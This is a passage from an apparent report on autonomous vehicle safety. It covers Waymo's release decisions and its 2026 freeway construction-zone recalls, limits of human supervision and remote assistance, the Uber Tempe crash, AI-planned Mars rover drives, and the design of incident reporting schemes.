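Several of these criteria concern the company's work more than the car's driving. A release fails "system safety" if the analyses are incomplete, whatever its crash rate in simulation. The high-severity criterion also deals with a problem from York's method, that nobody can list every dangerous scenario. If engineers discover new ones every week, their list is incomplete. A falling rate of discovery is encouraging, though it could mean that they keep searching in the same places.

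Each release criterion has an owner, who proposes targets and writes a report on the release. A steering committee of senior leaders reviews the reports and drafts a recommendation. The Safety Board approves the targets before the evaluation and the release after it. No criterion formally outranks the others. Favarò and colleagues say that one failing indicator seldom decides whether a release goes ahead, although single events have blocked or restricted deployments in the past.

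At this gate, residual risk means the risk Waymo predicts for one release in particular places and at a particular scale, so the board can lower it without changing the software. It can exclude dense fog from the ODD, introduce the release to a few cars at a time, cap the fleet's mileage, or drive more of the miles in cities where the company has fewer doubts about the release. If a release would cause one serious crash per 10 million miles, a cap of a million miles limits the expected number of such crashes to 0.1.

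The cap limits the total harm by exposing fewer people to the cars, but it leaves the risk per mile unchanged. A cyclist beside one of the cars is in as much danger as before. A cap is therefore a sensible response to doubt about rare events, where the company needs miles to learn, but a poor one when the doubt is about something the car will meet every night.

Outsiders can't check how strict the gate is. The paper contains no numerical targets, the board combines the twelve results by judgement, and everyone in the three groups works for Waymo. Favarò and colleagues argue that industry and regulators should first agree on what to measure and then on minimum benchmarks. For now, the clearest evidence about the gate is how releases have performed after passing it.

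### Why a little exposure can justify more

Staged deployment assumes that a good record at one stage is a reason to allow the next. The accident count alone gives little support for this. After a million miles without a serious accident, the upper bound on the accident rate under the 3/n rule is still three per million miles, so a company that then drove ten million miles could expect up to thirty serious accidents.

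Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping Confidence in Future Safety Based on Past Safe Operation*, give a better argument, which starts from what an assessor already believes. In a simplified version, the engineering evidence makes her 90% confident that the car has no flaw that could cause a serious accident in its present conditions. If she is wrong, it has some accident rate r, which she doesn't know, so she assumes whichever rate makes her prediction worst. The car then drives n miles without an accident. Her chance of seeing none in the next m miles is

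(0.9 + 0.1e^(−r(n+m))) / (0.9 + 0.1e^(−rn)).

Before the first mile, the worst case is that a flawed car is certain to crash, so the chance of an accident-free first stage is 90%. After a million miles without an accident, the chance of another accident-free million is at least 97.4%. The worst case is now a car that has about 0.72 accidents per million miles, because a terrible car would probably have crashed already and a nearly perfect one probably won't crash in the next million miles either.

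The limit on accident risk depends heavily on the size of the next stage. At the start, the risk could have been as high as 10%. After one million miles without an accident, it is at most 2.6% for another million miles, but could be as high as 7.3% if the company goes straight to another ten million. Doubling the total mileage at each stage keeps the limit at 2.6%.

The argument needs four premises:

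- The assessor has good reason for her initial confidence.
- Someone would have noticed an accident if there had been one.
- A flawed car has accidents independently and at a constant rate.
- The next stage resembles the last.

The initial confidence has to come from the safety case, and nobody has a reliable way to turn a safety case into a probability. If that confidence is 50% rather than 90%, a million miles without an accident guarantees only an 83% chance of another million without one. Operating experience can therefore strengthen an argument for safety, but it can't replace one. If a flaw causes an accident, the calculation no longer applies, because the assessor now knows that the software had a flaw. After a repair, she has to decide again how much she trusts the software.

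The last premise fails whenever a company moves to a different kind of road. For its freeway service, Waymo used the software and sensors from its city driving and added closed-course and simulation tests, according to CBT News' *Waymo launches first U.S. driverless freeway rides in major cities*. Millions of miles on city streets are good evidence that the car recognises a traffic light, but hardly any evidence that it will recognise a closed lane at freeway speed. For that hazard, n is close to zero, so the assessor is back at her initial confidence.

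Freeway miles can be the wrong thing to count. A fleet might drive a million of them but pass only 200 closures, so its record on closures would consist of 200 cases. Those cases may not be independent, because the same roadworks can mislead one car after another if they all run the same software.

### The freeway case

Waymo extended its driverless service to California's freeways in November 2025. Construction zones were already a known weakness. In May 2024, NHTSA had sent the company a request for information that listed driving into construction zones among the incidents under investigation.

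NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo submitted on 17 June 2026, is the main record of how the company came to restrict freeway driving. On 11 April, one of its cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into planned freeway roadworks, and five similar events followed on 19 April. Waymo's Field Safety Committee began reviewing them on 20 April. The committee restricted freeway driving until the company had better information about closures and a better response to them.

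On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones from the adjacent lane into closed freeway lanes. The software had given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. The committee restricted freeway driving again the next day. The Safety Board asked for more information on 1 June and decided on a recall on 8 June. The recall covered all 3,871 vehicles with Waymo's fifth-generation system that could drive on freeways without a driver.

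According to NHTSA's amended report of 2 July, the new software recognises construction zones better, gives them more weight relative to other hazards and slows the car when it may be in one. Waymo also improved its information about planned closures and gave remote staff more ability to help a car that had entered a construction zone. It began updating the cars on 16 June, started returning them to freeways on 25 June and finished the updates by 29 June. Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* dates the return to July, possibly because passenger rides resumed later.

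Waymo cars began entering closed lanes again on 1 October. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) summarises a second recall report, NHTSA 26E086, which records eight such entries by 6 November. That day Waymo narrowed its operating scope to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes". On 9 November, three more cars drove into lanes that workers had closed with cones, bringing the total to eleven entries in forty days.

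Two days later, California's DMV barred Waymo from driving or testing on the state's freeways without a person at the wheel, calling the repeated entries an "imminent hazard to public safety". *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026) reports that the department cited three cars that entered a construction zone on 5 November. These are probably not the three cars from 9 November, although the accounts could be giving different dates for the same event.

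The DMV also cited a car on Interstate 280 that tried to get past highway patrol vehicles on 6 November. The officers were holding back traffic so that workers could clear debris. According to Freedom Bunker, several of them had to use their cruisers to block the car. The June remedy had improved the response to emergency vehicles, but only when the car detected that it might be in a construction zone.

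Waymo stopped freeway rides in all five of its freeway markets on the day of the ban, including those in Arizona, Texas and Florida, where California has no authority. On 19 November it filed two recalls. Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that they cover all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles. One recall concerns closed freeway lanes. The other concerns officers who direct traffic by hand, and follows a collision in which a car obeyed an officer who was then hidden from view.

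Waymo finished the update for hand signals on 6 November, before it filed that recall. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that the company was still working on the remedy for closed lanes on 20 November. California's ban has no end date. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* adds that Waymo must provide evidence that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road situations. The DMV will then review the corrections.

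#### Advancing on the evidence of a repair

Waymo twice returned to freeways after fixing the causes it had found. In April its cars had missed ramp closure signs, so the company improved its handling of closures. In May the cars entered closures a different way, by driving between cones from the next lane. The June software addressed that too, but cars began entering closures again in October.

A repair addresses the cause of past failures, but the decision to advance to the next stage has to depend on whether cars now stay out of closed lanes. Showing that requires a count of the closures they have encountered and avoided. Waymo may have had such a count, but the recall reports don't include one.

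Without the number of freeway miles and closures in each period, nobody outside the company can say how much the June remedy helped. The report lists thirteen entries in the 38 days from 11 April to 18 May, and the later one lists eleven in 40 days. The totals are similar, but the rates may not be, because the number of miles and closures may have been very different. Clustered entries make the comparison harder still, since seven entries on one day in the Bay Area could come from seven separate mistakes or from one mistake that seven cars repeated.

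The quiet summer also shows that a clean period can mislead. If there were no entries in the 98 days between 25 June and 1 October, a constant rate above three per 98 days was unlikely. At that rate, we would expect about one entry in the next 40 days. There were eleven, which is far too many for chance, so something must have changed, perhaps the amount of freeway driving, the roadworks or the software. A company that watches only the total would notice such a change late.

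#### Retreating before anyone is hurt

Waymo and the state were right to scale back deployment after the closed-lane events that Waymo reported, even though none led to a collision or injury. A car travelling at speed among road workers is dangerous even if it hits no one, and requiring an injury before restricting deployment would leave workers exposed to that danger until one of them was hurt.

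Waymo cites its lower crash rates, as Potter (2026) notes in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, but those rates exclude freeways. They support letting the cars keep driving on city streets, as California did, but don't show whether the cars are safe on freeways.

Waymo's retreats varied in speed. In April, nine days passed between the first entry and the committee's first meeting, and five of the six entries came on the eighth day. In May, the committee imposed restrictions the next day. In the autumn, 36 days passed between the first entry and the narrowing on 6 November. The company may have taken smaller measures in between, but a rule such as "two entries in a week close the freeways until the cause is known" would have left less room for delay.

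Lambert (2026), in *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*, described how the company was also expanding at the time, with a late October expansion that included Los Angeles and the Bay Area. That isn't necessarily inconsistent, because one permission can grow while another shrinks if the evidence for each is separate. But a wider service area can also bring more freeway trips, which would increase the company's exposure to a hazard it hasn't controlled.

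#### Narrowing an ODD

The three entries of 9 November are the most instructive because they came after Waymo had tried to keep its cars away from closed lanes. An ODD that excludes closed lanes works only if someone can tell which lanes are closed. If the car has to identify them, the restriction depends on the ability that is in doubt. The farm robot in York's method has the same problem with snow.

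A map can help with roadworks if the highway authority announces them in advance and the crew closes the planned lane at the planned time, but not when workers close a lane at short notice or a patrol car slows traffic because of debris. A ban on all freeways is much cruder, but because their locations are fixed, the operator can block them in the route planner and check its logs to confirm that no car has used one.

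A company that narrows an ODD after a failure should base the new boundary on something it can identify without the failed function. This can exclude more trips than the failure would have affected. Riders lost every freeway trip, including the great majority that would have met no closure. A more exact boundary becomes reasonable once the company has shown that it can detect closures, and it can collect that evidence with a person at the wheel. Waymo has said that it is continuing freeway tests this way.

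### Bystanders who never agreed

Waymo first offered freeway rides to riders who had opted in, but road workers in construction zones had no choice about whether the cars drove past them. Medical researchers need consent from the people on whom they test a new drug, and critics of road testing ask why a car company should be held to a lower standard.

People on a road don't consent to the particular risks that others bring to it. States license sixteen-year-olds without asking pedestrians, and a rule that required everyone's agreement would keep most vehicles off the road, including all new ones. But people can reasonably demand that a public authority decide on their behalf whether to allow a trial of automated vehicles, that the risk to them be no greater than the one it replaces, and that somebody stop the trial if the risk turns out to be greater. Learner drivers have an instructor for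 the same reason, but an automated driver's mistake, unlike a learner's, can recur the same day in other cars running the same software.

Supporters of early deployment reply that delay also leads to deaths. Waymo's own figures give this argument some support. If average human drivers had driven the fleet's miles in the first half of 2026, there would have been about 20 more crashes with a serious injury or death. This estimate assumes that the replacement drivers would be average and that the company's figures are accurate, but even half that number would be a serious consequence of waiting.

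The reply is much weaker for an early stage of deployment. A few dozen cars save hardly anyone, however well they drive. They mainly produce knowledge, so the road workers would be taking a risk that may protect passengers in other cities years later. That risk can be justified, but it needs better grounds than the record of a mature fleet on different roads.

Companies can also test cars with a trained person at the wheel, so driverless testing and no testing are not the only options. The car passes the same closures, and engineers can record what the software was about to do each time the person takes over. This is slower and costs money, and the person may react too late. For a hazard that the cars have repeatedly failed to recognise, it is still the fairer way to collect evidence, because the company spends more to reduce the risk to road workers.

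## Human supervision

People can supervise an autonomous machine in several roles, including that of a trained operator at the wheel. The roles differ in what the person can prevent and how much time they have to do it.

| Role | What the person can prevent | Time available |
|---|---|---|
| Approving a plan before it runs | Mistakes that are visible in the plan | As long as the machine can wait, sometimes hours |
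| Watching, with the power to intervene | Any mistake the person spots early enough | A few seconds in traffic |
| Taking over on request | Harm from a problem that the machine has recognised | The seconds between the alert and the hazard |
| Giving remote assistance | A long blockage, or a poor choice by a car that is waiting for advice | Seconds to minutes |
| Stopping a whole fleet | Repeats of a failure in other machines | Minutes to days after the first failure |

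People can supervise a machine at different times and with different degrees of control. Someone who approves a pallet truck's route before the night shift can keep it off a wet ramp, but can't protect a worker who steps out from behind a rack. A colleague walking beside the truck with a stop button might be able to. Under UN Regulation No. 185, the fallback user takes over on request. In remote assistance, a person advises a machine that keeps control of its own movement, whereas in remote driving the person steers it from a distance. Stopping a whole fleet comes too late for the first victim, but it can prevent the same fault from injuring others when every machine runs the same software.

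A maker may want to count a human supervisor as a safety measure, alongside the brakes and sensors, because the supervisor can correct the machine's dangerous mistakes. This works only if the supervisor is available when a mistake happens, notices it, understands what to do, and can act in time. If each of these four conditions held in 90% of dangerous situations, independently of the others, the supervisor would prevent harm in only about 66% of those situations.

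### Noticing

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that automating an industrial process can increase the problems with its human operator instead of eliminating them. She was writing about plants where automatic controls did the routine work and people handled anything abnormal. Her first irony, as *The ironies of human factors* (2025) summarises it, is that the more advanced the control system is, the more crucial the operator's contribution becomes.

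Of her arguments, the one about attention matters most for driverless cars. She says that even a highly motivated person can't keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on something where very little happens, in a passage quoted in *Ironies of automation* (2020), a blog post on her paper. She cites the psychologist Norman Mackworth, whose best-known experiment had people watch a pointer step round a blank clock face for two hours and press a key whenever it made a double jump. They missed about 16% of the double jumps in the first half hour and about 26% in the second, and then got only slightly worse.

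Bainbridge's claim that sustained attention is "impossible" is too strong, since Mackworth's volunteers still caught most of the jumps. But a supervisor who misses a quarter of the failures is a weak safety measure. The volunteers also had a jump to catch every two or three minutes, while the operator of a good self-driving car may wait weeks for a dangerous mistake.

Operators can become less attentive as the software improves, which offsets some of the gain in safety. Suppose a test car makes a dangerous mistake every 10,000 miles and its operator catches 90% of them, so one gets through every 100,000 miles. Engineers then improve the software so that it makes a mistake only every 100,000 miles. If the operator has relaxed and now catches only half of them, one gets through every 200,000 miles, so a tenfold improvement in the software has only halved the rate of uncaught mistakes.

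The numbers are invented, but research has found that people are worse at detecting failures in systems that seldom fail. The US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, reviewed this research after a fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona. The board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) cites evidence of "automation complacency", or inadequate monitoring of an automated system, from air traffic control, aviation crashes and the grounding of a passenger ship.

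### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, software was driving a test car from Uber's Advanced Technologies Group when the car killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road. The operator's job was to watch the road with her hands above the steering wheel and her foot above the brake, and to take over in an emergency.

| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| About 6 | The operator looks down towards her phone |
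| 5.6 | The car's radar detects the pedestrian, and the software classifies her as a vehicle |
| 3.9 | The car comes out of a curve, and an attentive driver could now be expected to see her |
| About 2 | Last moment at which full braking would stop the car before it reaches her |
| 1.2 | The software recognises an emergency, and holds back its response for one second |
| About 1 | The operator looks up |
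| 0.2 | An alarm sounds as the software plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | The operator starts to steer |

The software kept reclassifying the pedestrian as a vehicle, a bicycle or "other". Each time, it discarded the record of her earlier movement, so it couldn't predict where she was going. It also had no provision for people crossing a road away from a crosswalk.

The operator was streaming a television show. She was looking down for 34% of the 31.5 minutes the car was moving on public roads, and she looked down 23 times in roughly the last three minutes. The investigators concluded that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to respond, probably enough to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

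The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause of the crash, but also blamed Uber. About five months before the crash, Uber had gone from two operators per car to one. Each car had a camera facing the operator, but supervisors said they rarely reviewed the recordings. Uber's fleet had driven this route about 50,000 times, so an operator had little reason to expect trouble on the next lap.

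Uber had weakened other safeguards too. It switched off the car's original Volvo emergency braking whenever its own software was driving, because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movements, assuming perfect sensors. Its system avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to below 10 miles per hour in the other three. Uber's software held back hard braking to avoid reacting to false alarms, and the company relied on the operator to step in if the danger was real.

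Earlier in the same trip, the operator had taken control three seconds after an alert that the software was disengaging. She responded to an alert that time, but she didn't keep watching without one. Given a three-second response, an alarm 1.2 seconds before impact would still have come too late. To rely on her to take over when alerted, Uber would have needed software that recognised the danger much sooner.

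When Uber resumed testing, it put a second operator back in each car. It also installed cameras that alert the second operator when the driver looks away for several seconds, kept Volvo's emergency braking on, and stopped holding back the software's response in emergencies. The last two changes protect pedestrians even if both operators are distracted.

### Understanding

People who notice a problem also need to know what is happening. Bainbridge observed that operators of manually controlled plants might arrive a quarter to half an hour before taking over, to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who has to take over suddenly from automation has no such time and acts on very little information. In an earlier incident during Uber's tests, an operator took control to avoid an oncoming vehicle that had entered the lane, steered away and hit a parked car. That may have been the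 better outcome, but it shows that even a fast takeover can end in a collision.

Remote assistants have a narrower view of the scene and often only seconds to study it. In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey asked seven American operators of self-driving vehicles about these workers, and his office published the seven replies together. Interiano (2026) answered for Aurora, which runs driverless lorries, in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*. Waymo replied that its assistants don't continuously watch any vehicle, but answer specific requests and then return to a general pool.

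Having people advise the machine only when it requests help spares them the boredom of watching it, but the machine then has to detect when it needs help. A car that doesn't recognise a closed freeway lane won't request advice about it.

All seven companies assured Senator Edward J. Markey that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice from remote assistants. His office's report, *Remote Back Seat Operators*, contrasts these assurances with a National Transportation Safety Board finding that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended, after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant. The report raises the questions of whether the assistant had an American driving licence and whether the assistant saw delayed images, but it has no evidence on either.

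The school bus case suggests a limit to the assurance. A car can reject a suggested path if its sensors detect a cyclist there. It is less able to reject a wrong answer about what a scene means, because it requested help when its own interpretation was uncertain. A safety case that treats the car and the assistant as independent checks on each other will overstate the protection in these situations, but one incident can't show how often they occur.

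There is also a case for human judgement. *The ironies of human factors* argues that variation in human performance is an asset that the usual safety measures depend on, though human factors specialists tend to treat it as a liability to control. Accident reports give a one-sided picture because they rarely cover operators who brake in time. People can make sense of a policeman's wave or an improvised road closure that no engineer anticipated. Whether that helps depends heavily on how long they have to respond.

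### Acting in time

In a typical takeover experiment, a volunteer sits in a driving simulator, perhaps playing a game on a phone, while the automation drives. The experimenters create a problem, such as a stopped car ahead, and the simulator may sound an alert. They measure how long the volunteer takes to steer or brake. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combines 129 studies of this kind.

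Volunteers took over sooner, on average, when the situation was urgent, when they had no handheld device or visual task, and when the alert used sound or vibration. They were also faster if they had already been through a takeover in the same experiment. Age had no consistent effect. The result for urgency means that some volunteers who responded slowly could have responded faster if they had needed to. The result for practice suggests that real drivers may be slower than the volunteers, because a driver on a motorway may not have had to take over for months.

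Martens and Zhang (2020), in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, caution that individual drivers could have taken much longer to respond than the mean takeover times they analysed, and that collisions come from these outliers. They also note that the analysis covered how fast people took over, but not how well they then drove.

Distractions that increase the average takeover time also tend to make takeover times more variable. Suppose, for illustration, that takeover times average 3 seconds, with a standard deviation of 1.5 seconds, and follow a lognormal distribution, which has a long tail of slow responses. One driver in 100 then needs more than 8 seconds, enough time for a car at 30 metres per second to travel 240 metres. If a phone game doubles both the average and the standard deviation, one driver in 100 needs more than 16 seconds. A safety case therefore can't rest on the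 average takeover time.

The connection adds a further delay for remote staff. Waymo reports a typical one-way delay of 150 milliseconds for its American centres and 250 milliseconds for those in the Philippines. Senator Edward J. Markey's office considers the difference a serious safety risk and cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous.

In remote assistance, human response time is a bigger problem than connection delay. Waymo says its assistants take "a matter of seconds" to answer. A car at 30 miles per hour covers about 3.4 metres in 250 milliseconds, but 67 metres in five seconds. The assistants therefore couldn't prevent an imminent collision even over a perfect connection, and Waymo says this isn't their purpose.

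The delay matters more at Tesla, whose staff may drive a car remotely as a last resort. They can take control only at 2 miles per hour or less, and may then drive at up to 10. At that speed, a car travels 1.3 metres during a 300-millisecond delay, which is enough to hit someone standing close to it. Tesla didn't tell Markey how long its delays are.

### How many people are enough

If 1,000 driverless vehicles each request help once every two hours, the fleet sends 500 requests an hour. If each request takes an assistant one minute, that is 500 minutes of work per hour, enough to keep about 8.3 assistants busy on average.

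Eight assistants would fall steadily behind. With ten, about half of the requests would wait, and the average delay across all requests would be about 18 seconds. With twelve, the average delay would fall to about 3 seconds. These estimates use the standard queueing formula for requests that arrive at random and vary in length. A few spare assistants therefore make the service look very responsive on an ordinary day.

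A city-wide fault that makes requests ten times as frequent would keep about 83 people busy. If only ten are on duty, they can answer 600 requests an hour, while the fleet initially sends 5,000. In the worst case, each car stops and sends no new requests until it gets an answer. More than half the fleet would then be stationary within about 12 minutes. The queue would stop growing when only 120 cars were still moving, because they would send 600 requests an hour. The other 880 would be stopped in the street, each waiting nearly an hour and a half.

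#### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off many of its traffic lights. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask staff for confirmation before they proceed. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many requests came at once that the staff fell behind, and cars waiting for answers added to the congestion.

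Waymo eventually paused the service and told the fleet to pull over and park, then brought the cars back to their depots in waves. This fleet stop kept more cars from joining the jam, but the cars that had already stopped were a hazard. According to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA), officials at a later city hearing discussed at least three Waymo cars that had hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires. The surge in requests also delayed answers on Waymo's hotline for emergency crews.

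One event can undermine several of the premises at once. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the power cut also knocked out mobile phone networks, which remote help depends on. Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law and policy, notes that some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might have had to free particular cars first. If that doubled the time per request, the example would require 167 people instead of 83.

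Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the stoppage looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. The two aren't fully separate here, because Waymo had chosen to have its software request confirmations as a precaution when the fleet was smaller, and its main remedy was a software update that tells cars about power cuts. According to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Missy Cummings of George Mason University thinks the episode shows a need to regulate how companies use remote staff.

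#### What the companies disclose

Waymo (2026) says that about 70 remote assistants were on duty worldwide at any given time in February 2026, for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles. It hasn't published the number on duty during the power cut. At the request rate in the example, 3,000 vehicles would keep 25 people busy, so 70 would be ample on a normal day. But if requests rose tenfold in a city with a third of the cars, those cars would need 83 people and the rest of the fleet another 17, for a total of 100. Also, not every assistant is trained for every type of request.

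The true requirement could be much lower. Waymo told Markey that its cars resolve the vast majority of requests themselves before an assistant answers. Outsiders cannot check this, because all seven companies refused to tell him how often their vehicles receive help.

Waymo's published figures put an upper limit on the average time human assistants can spend on each trip. Seventy assistants on duty around the clock provide 11,760 hours of work a week, and the fleet makes about 400,000 paid trips in that time. Even if the assistants were never idle, they could spend only about 1.8 minutes per trip. People therefore cannot be secretly driving the cars most of the time, but the figures do not show how often a trip would go wrong without the assistants.

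The other replies describe how companies manage their assistants' availability. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, monitors how busy its assistants are and, when needed, makes fewer robotaxis available, calls in more staff or moves work to another centre. Aurora's assistants work 12-hour shifts, while May Mobility's take a ten-minute break after every 75 minutes of work. Their jobs are probably less monotonous than watching a pointer, but tired assistants can still misread a scene.

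### When there is time to check

Supervision works much better if the machine can wait. In late 2025, a signal took about 20 minutes to reach Mars, so nobody on Earth could steer a rover or stop it before it made a mistake. Instead, human planners study the terrain and send a route in advance as a series of waypoints, usually no more than 100 metres apart.

In December 2025, engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) used Claude, a general-purpose AI model, to plan a route for the Perseverance rover. According to JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026), the model analysed orbital images and slope data, identified hazards such as boulder fields and sand ripples, and produced a continuous path with waypoints. Before sending the commands to Perseverance, the engineers ran them through a virtual copy of the rover and checked more than 500,000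 variables. The rover drove 210 metres on 8 December and 246 metres on 10 December.

*Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive*, published by the model's developer, Anthropic, adds that JPL's engineers reviewed the plans and made minor changes. Ground-level images that the model hadn't received showed them the sand ripples on either side of a narrow corridor more clearly, so they split the route there into shorter segments. JPL says that the AI created the route "without the input of human route planners" and doesn't mention the changes. The two accounts are consistent if that phrase refers only to the first draft.

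The conditions were close to ideal for a human check. The reviewers had planned rover drives for years, could take their time, and had information the model lacked. They didn't need to foresee every rock, because the rover has its own system for avoiding obstacles between waypoints. An error in the plan would have endangered an expensive machine but no bystanders.

Two successful drives are too few to show how often such a plan would be dangerous, or how often a reviewer would miss the danger. By the calculation used for the truck's forty stops, they are compatible with a failure rate as high as 78%. According to Anthropic, the engineers estimate that the model could halve the time spent on route planning. The check stays as strong as before if people save that time only on drafting, but it weakens if they also review more quickly. A reviewer who has approved 200 good plans in a row may well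 look less carefully at the next.

The method would suit warehouse decisions that can be made in advance, such as which aisles pallet trucks use during the night shift. It can't protect a worker from a truck that fails to detect her, because that danger isn't in the plan.

### Counting a person in the safety case

A safety case has to specify the human supervisor's role, the hazard that person is supposed to prevent and the time available. An assessor can't test a claim as vague as "a trained operator supervises the vehicle". For example, a company could claim that a remote assistant frees a car stuck at a road closure within two minutes, but not that the assistant prevents the car from hitting a pedestrian.

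The maker then needs to measure how often the person succeeds under ordinary working conditions. Airport security services do this by inserting images of fictitious weapons into the X-ray pictures screeners examine. A remote assistance centre could similarly mix recorded scenes with known answers into the normal queue, including late in a shift. For operators at the wheel, engineers would have to stage failures on a track or in a simulator, where people are likely to be more alert than on a routine drive. By the 3/n rule, a claim that the person fails in less than 1% of cases needs about 300 correct responses in a row. Even the slowest of these responses has to fit into the time available.

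The case must also cover times when many machines need help at once. The maker should test its actual staffing against a surge caused by a power cut, with some connections down and each request taking longer than usual. The maker also needs a rule for taking vehicles off the road well before the queue becomes unmanageable, and a named person with the authority to apply it.

Interiano says Aurora's requirements already assume that a request may go unanswered, and that the lorry would then carry out a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway. This is a sound principle, but the maker has to show that there is somewhere safe to stop, and that emergency vehicles can still get through when a hundred cars stop in the same district. Regulators could demand, in confidence, the request rates and staffing figures behind these claims, which would answer the companies' objection to publishing them.

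Without such evidence, an assessor should give no credit for the human supervisor and ask whether the machine is safe enough alone. For hazards that develop within a second or two, the maker will usually need automatic protection, such as emergency braking or a separate runtime monitor. Even when good evidence supports credit for human supervision, the maker has to measure the operators' performance again if a new release makes failures much rarer, because the operators will have less practice and less reason to stay alert.

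## Incident reporting

An authority grants permission to operate based on predictions about software, brakes and supervisors, and it relies largely on the operator for evidence of whether those predictions are correct. What the operator must report depends on how the rules define an incident.

An accident injures someone or damages something. A near miss would have hurt someone if the timing had been slightly different. A rule violation breaks a law or a site rule, whether or not anyone is in danger. A departure from the ODD means the machine operates in conditions it wasn't designed for. One event can fall into several of these categories. For example, a pallet truck that skids on a wet floor and stops just short of a worker's foot has left its ODD and had a near miss.

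The main American scheme, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), covers only crashes, defined as physical impacts that cause, or allegedly cause, damage, injury or death. The definition includes crashes that a car contributed to without touching anything, for example by braking so that the two cars behind it collide. A crash must be reported only if the automation was engaged during the impact or in the 30 seconds before it, so a company can't avoid reporting a crash because the software handed over control at the last moment.

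| Event | Kind | Does NHTSA's order require a report? |
|---|---|---|
| A driverless car knocks a cyclist over | Accident | Yes, within five days |
| A cyclist swerves round the car and stays upright | Near miss | No |
| The car passes a stopped school bus and hits nobody | Rule violation | No |
| A car designed for dry roads drives through snow and arrives safely | Departure from the ODD | No |

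If one in 500 illegal passes of a school bus ended with the car hitting a child, there would still be an 82% chance of no crash after 100 passes, so a regulator that received only crash reports would probably not know about the violations. NHTSA learned that Waymo's cars were passing school buses largely because the school district in Austin, Texas, had cameras on its buses and complained. The Straits Times reports that the agency's latest inquiry into these violations covers nearly 3,000 cars. The cars' entries into closed freeway lanes also caused no collisions, and became public through recall reports and California's ban.

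Some commenters asked NHTSA to collect near misses as well. The agency refused in *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026), its May notice about renewing the order, because this would increase the burden on companies. It already expects about 110 companies to file 9,574 reports a year, each taking roughly two hours. That burden is a good reason not to ask engineers and lawyers to write up every hard stop, but a weaker reason to refuse monthly totals, which a company could calculate automatically from the cars' logs.

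The order also doesn't require a company to report a crash in which another driver rear-ends its driverless car, if nobody is hurt and the damage is below $1,000. NHTSA says that such "fender benders" seldom lead to useful action. But a car that brakes for cyclists who aren't there would produce this kind of crash, and the regulator would see the pattern only after a more serious crash.

### Three uses for a report

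Regulators use incident reports to find out whether a company breached its duties, so they need names, dates and evidence that a court will accept. Engineers use the reports to learn how to prevent further accidents, so they need a frank account of the causes but usually don't need names. Assessors can use the reports to test the safety case, for which they need to know the predictions it contains.

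The pallet truck's safety case was based on the assumption that the floor would be dry. A single report of the truck running at full speed through a puddle would disprove that assumption, even if the nearest worker was fifty metres away. The same report might be useless for enforcement, because no law was broken and no one was injured. The assessor would learn nothing about the truck's braking from a hundred reports of staff bumping it with hand trolleys while it was parked.

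If one report serves all three purposes, people who expect punishment have a reason to leave out details that others could learn from. NHTSA describes its order as an "early-warning mechanism" for defects, which puts it closest to enforcement. The UN rules focus more on the safety case. They require makers to monitor their systems continuously so that authorities can assess real-world performance after deployment (UN News, 2026). The link between a bad result and the approval still needs improvement. In October 2026 the European Commission proposed explicit steps from findings to corrective action and a review of the approval (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026).

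### Four schemes compared

| Scheme | Trigger | Deadline | Who sees the report | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NHTSA's order | A crash with the automation engaged | Five days if serious, otherwise the 15th of the next month | The public, apart from confidential parts | Up to $27,874 per violation per day |
| UN Regulation No. 185 | "Critical" and "significant" occurrences | No duty before 30 January 2027 at the earliest | Authorities, with confidentiality rules still under discussion | Depends on national law, and can include loss of approval |
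| EU AI Act | Serious harm, serious disruption of critical infrastructure or breach of fundamental-rights law | Usually 15 days at most, 10 after a death, 2 for infrastructure | National authorities | Set by member states |
| NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System | Anything that a pilot, controller or mechanic considers unsafe | None, but 10 days to qualify for protection | NASA, which publishes versions without names | None, because reports are voluntary |

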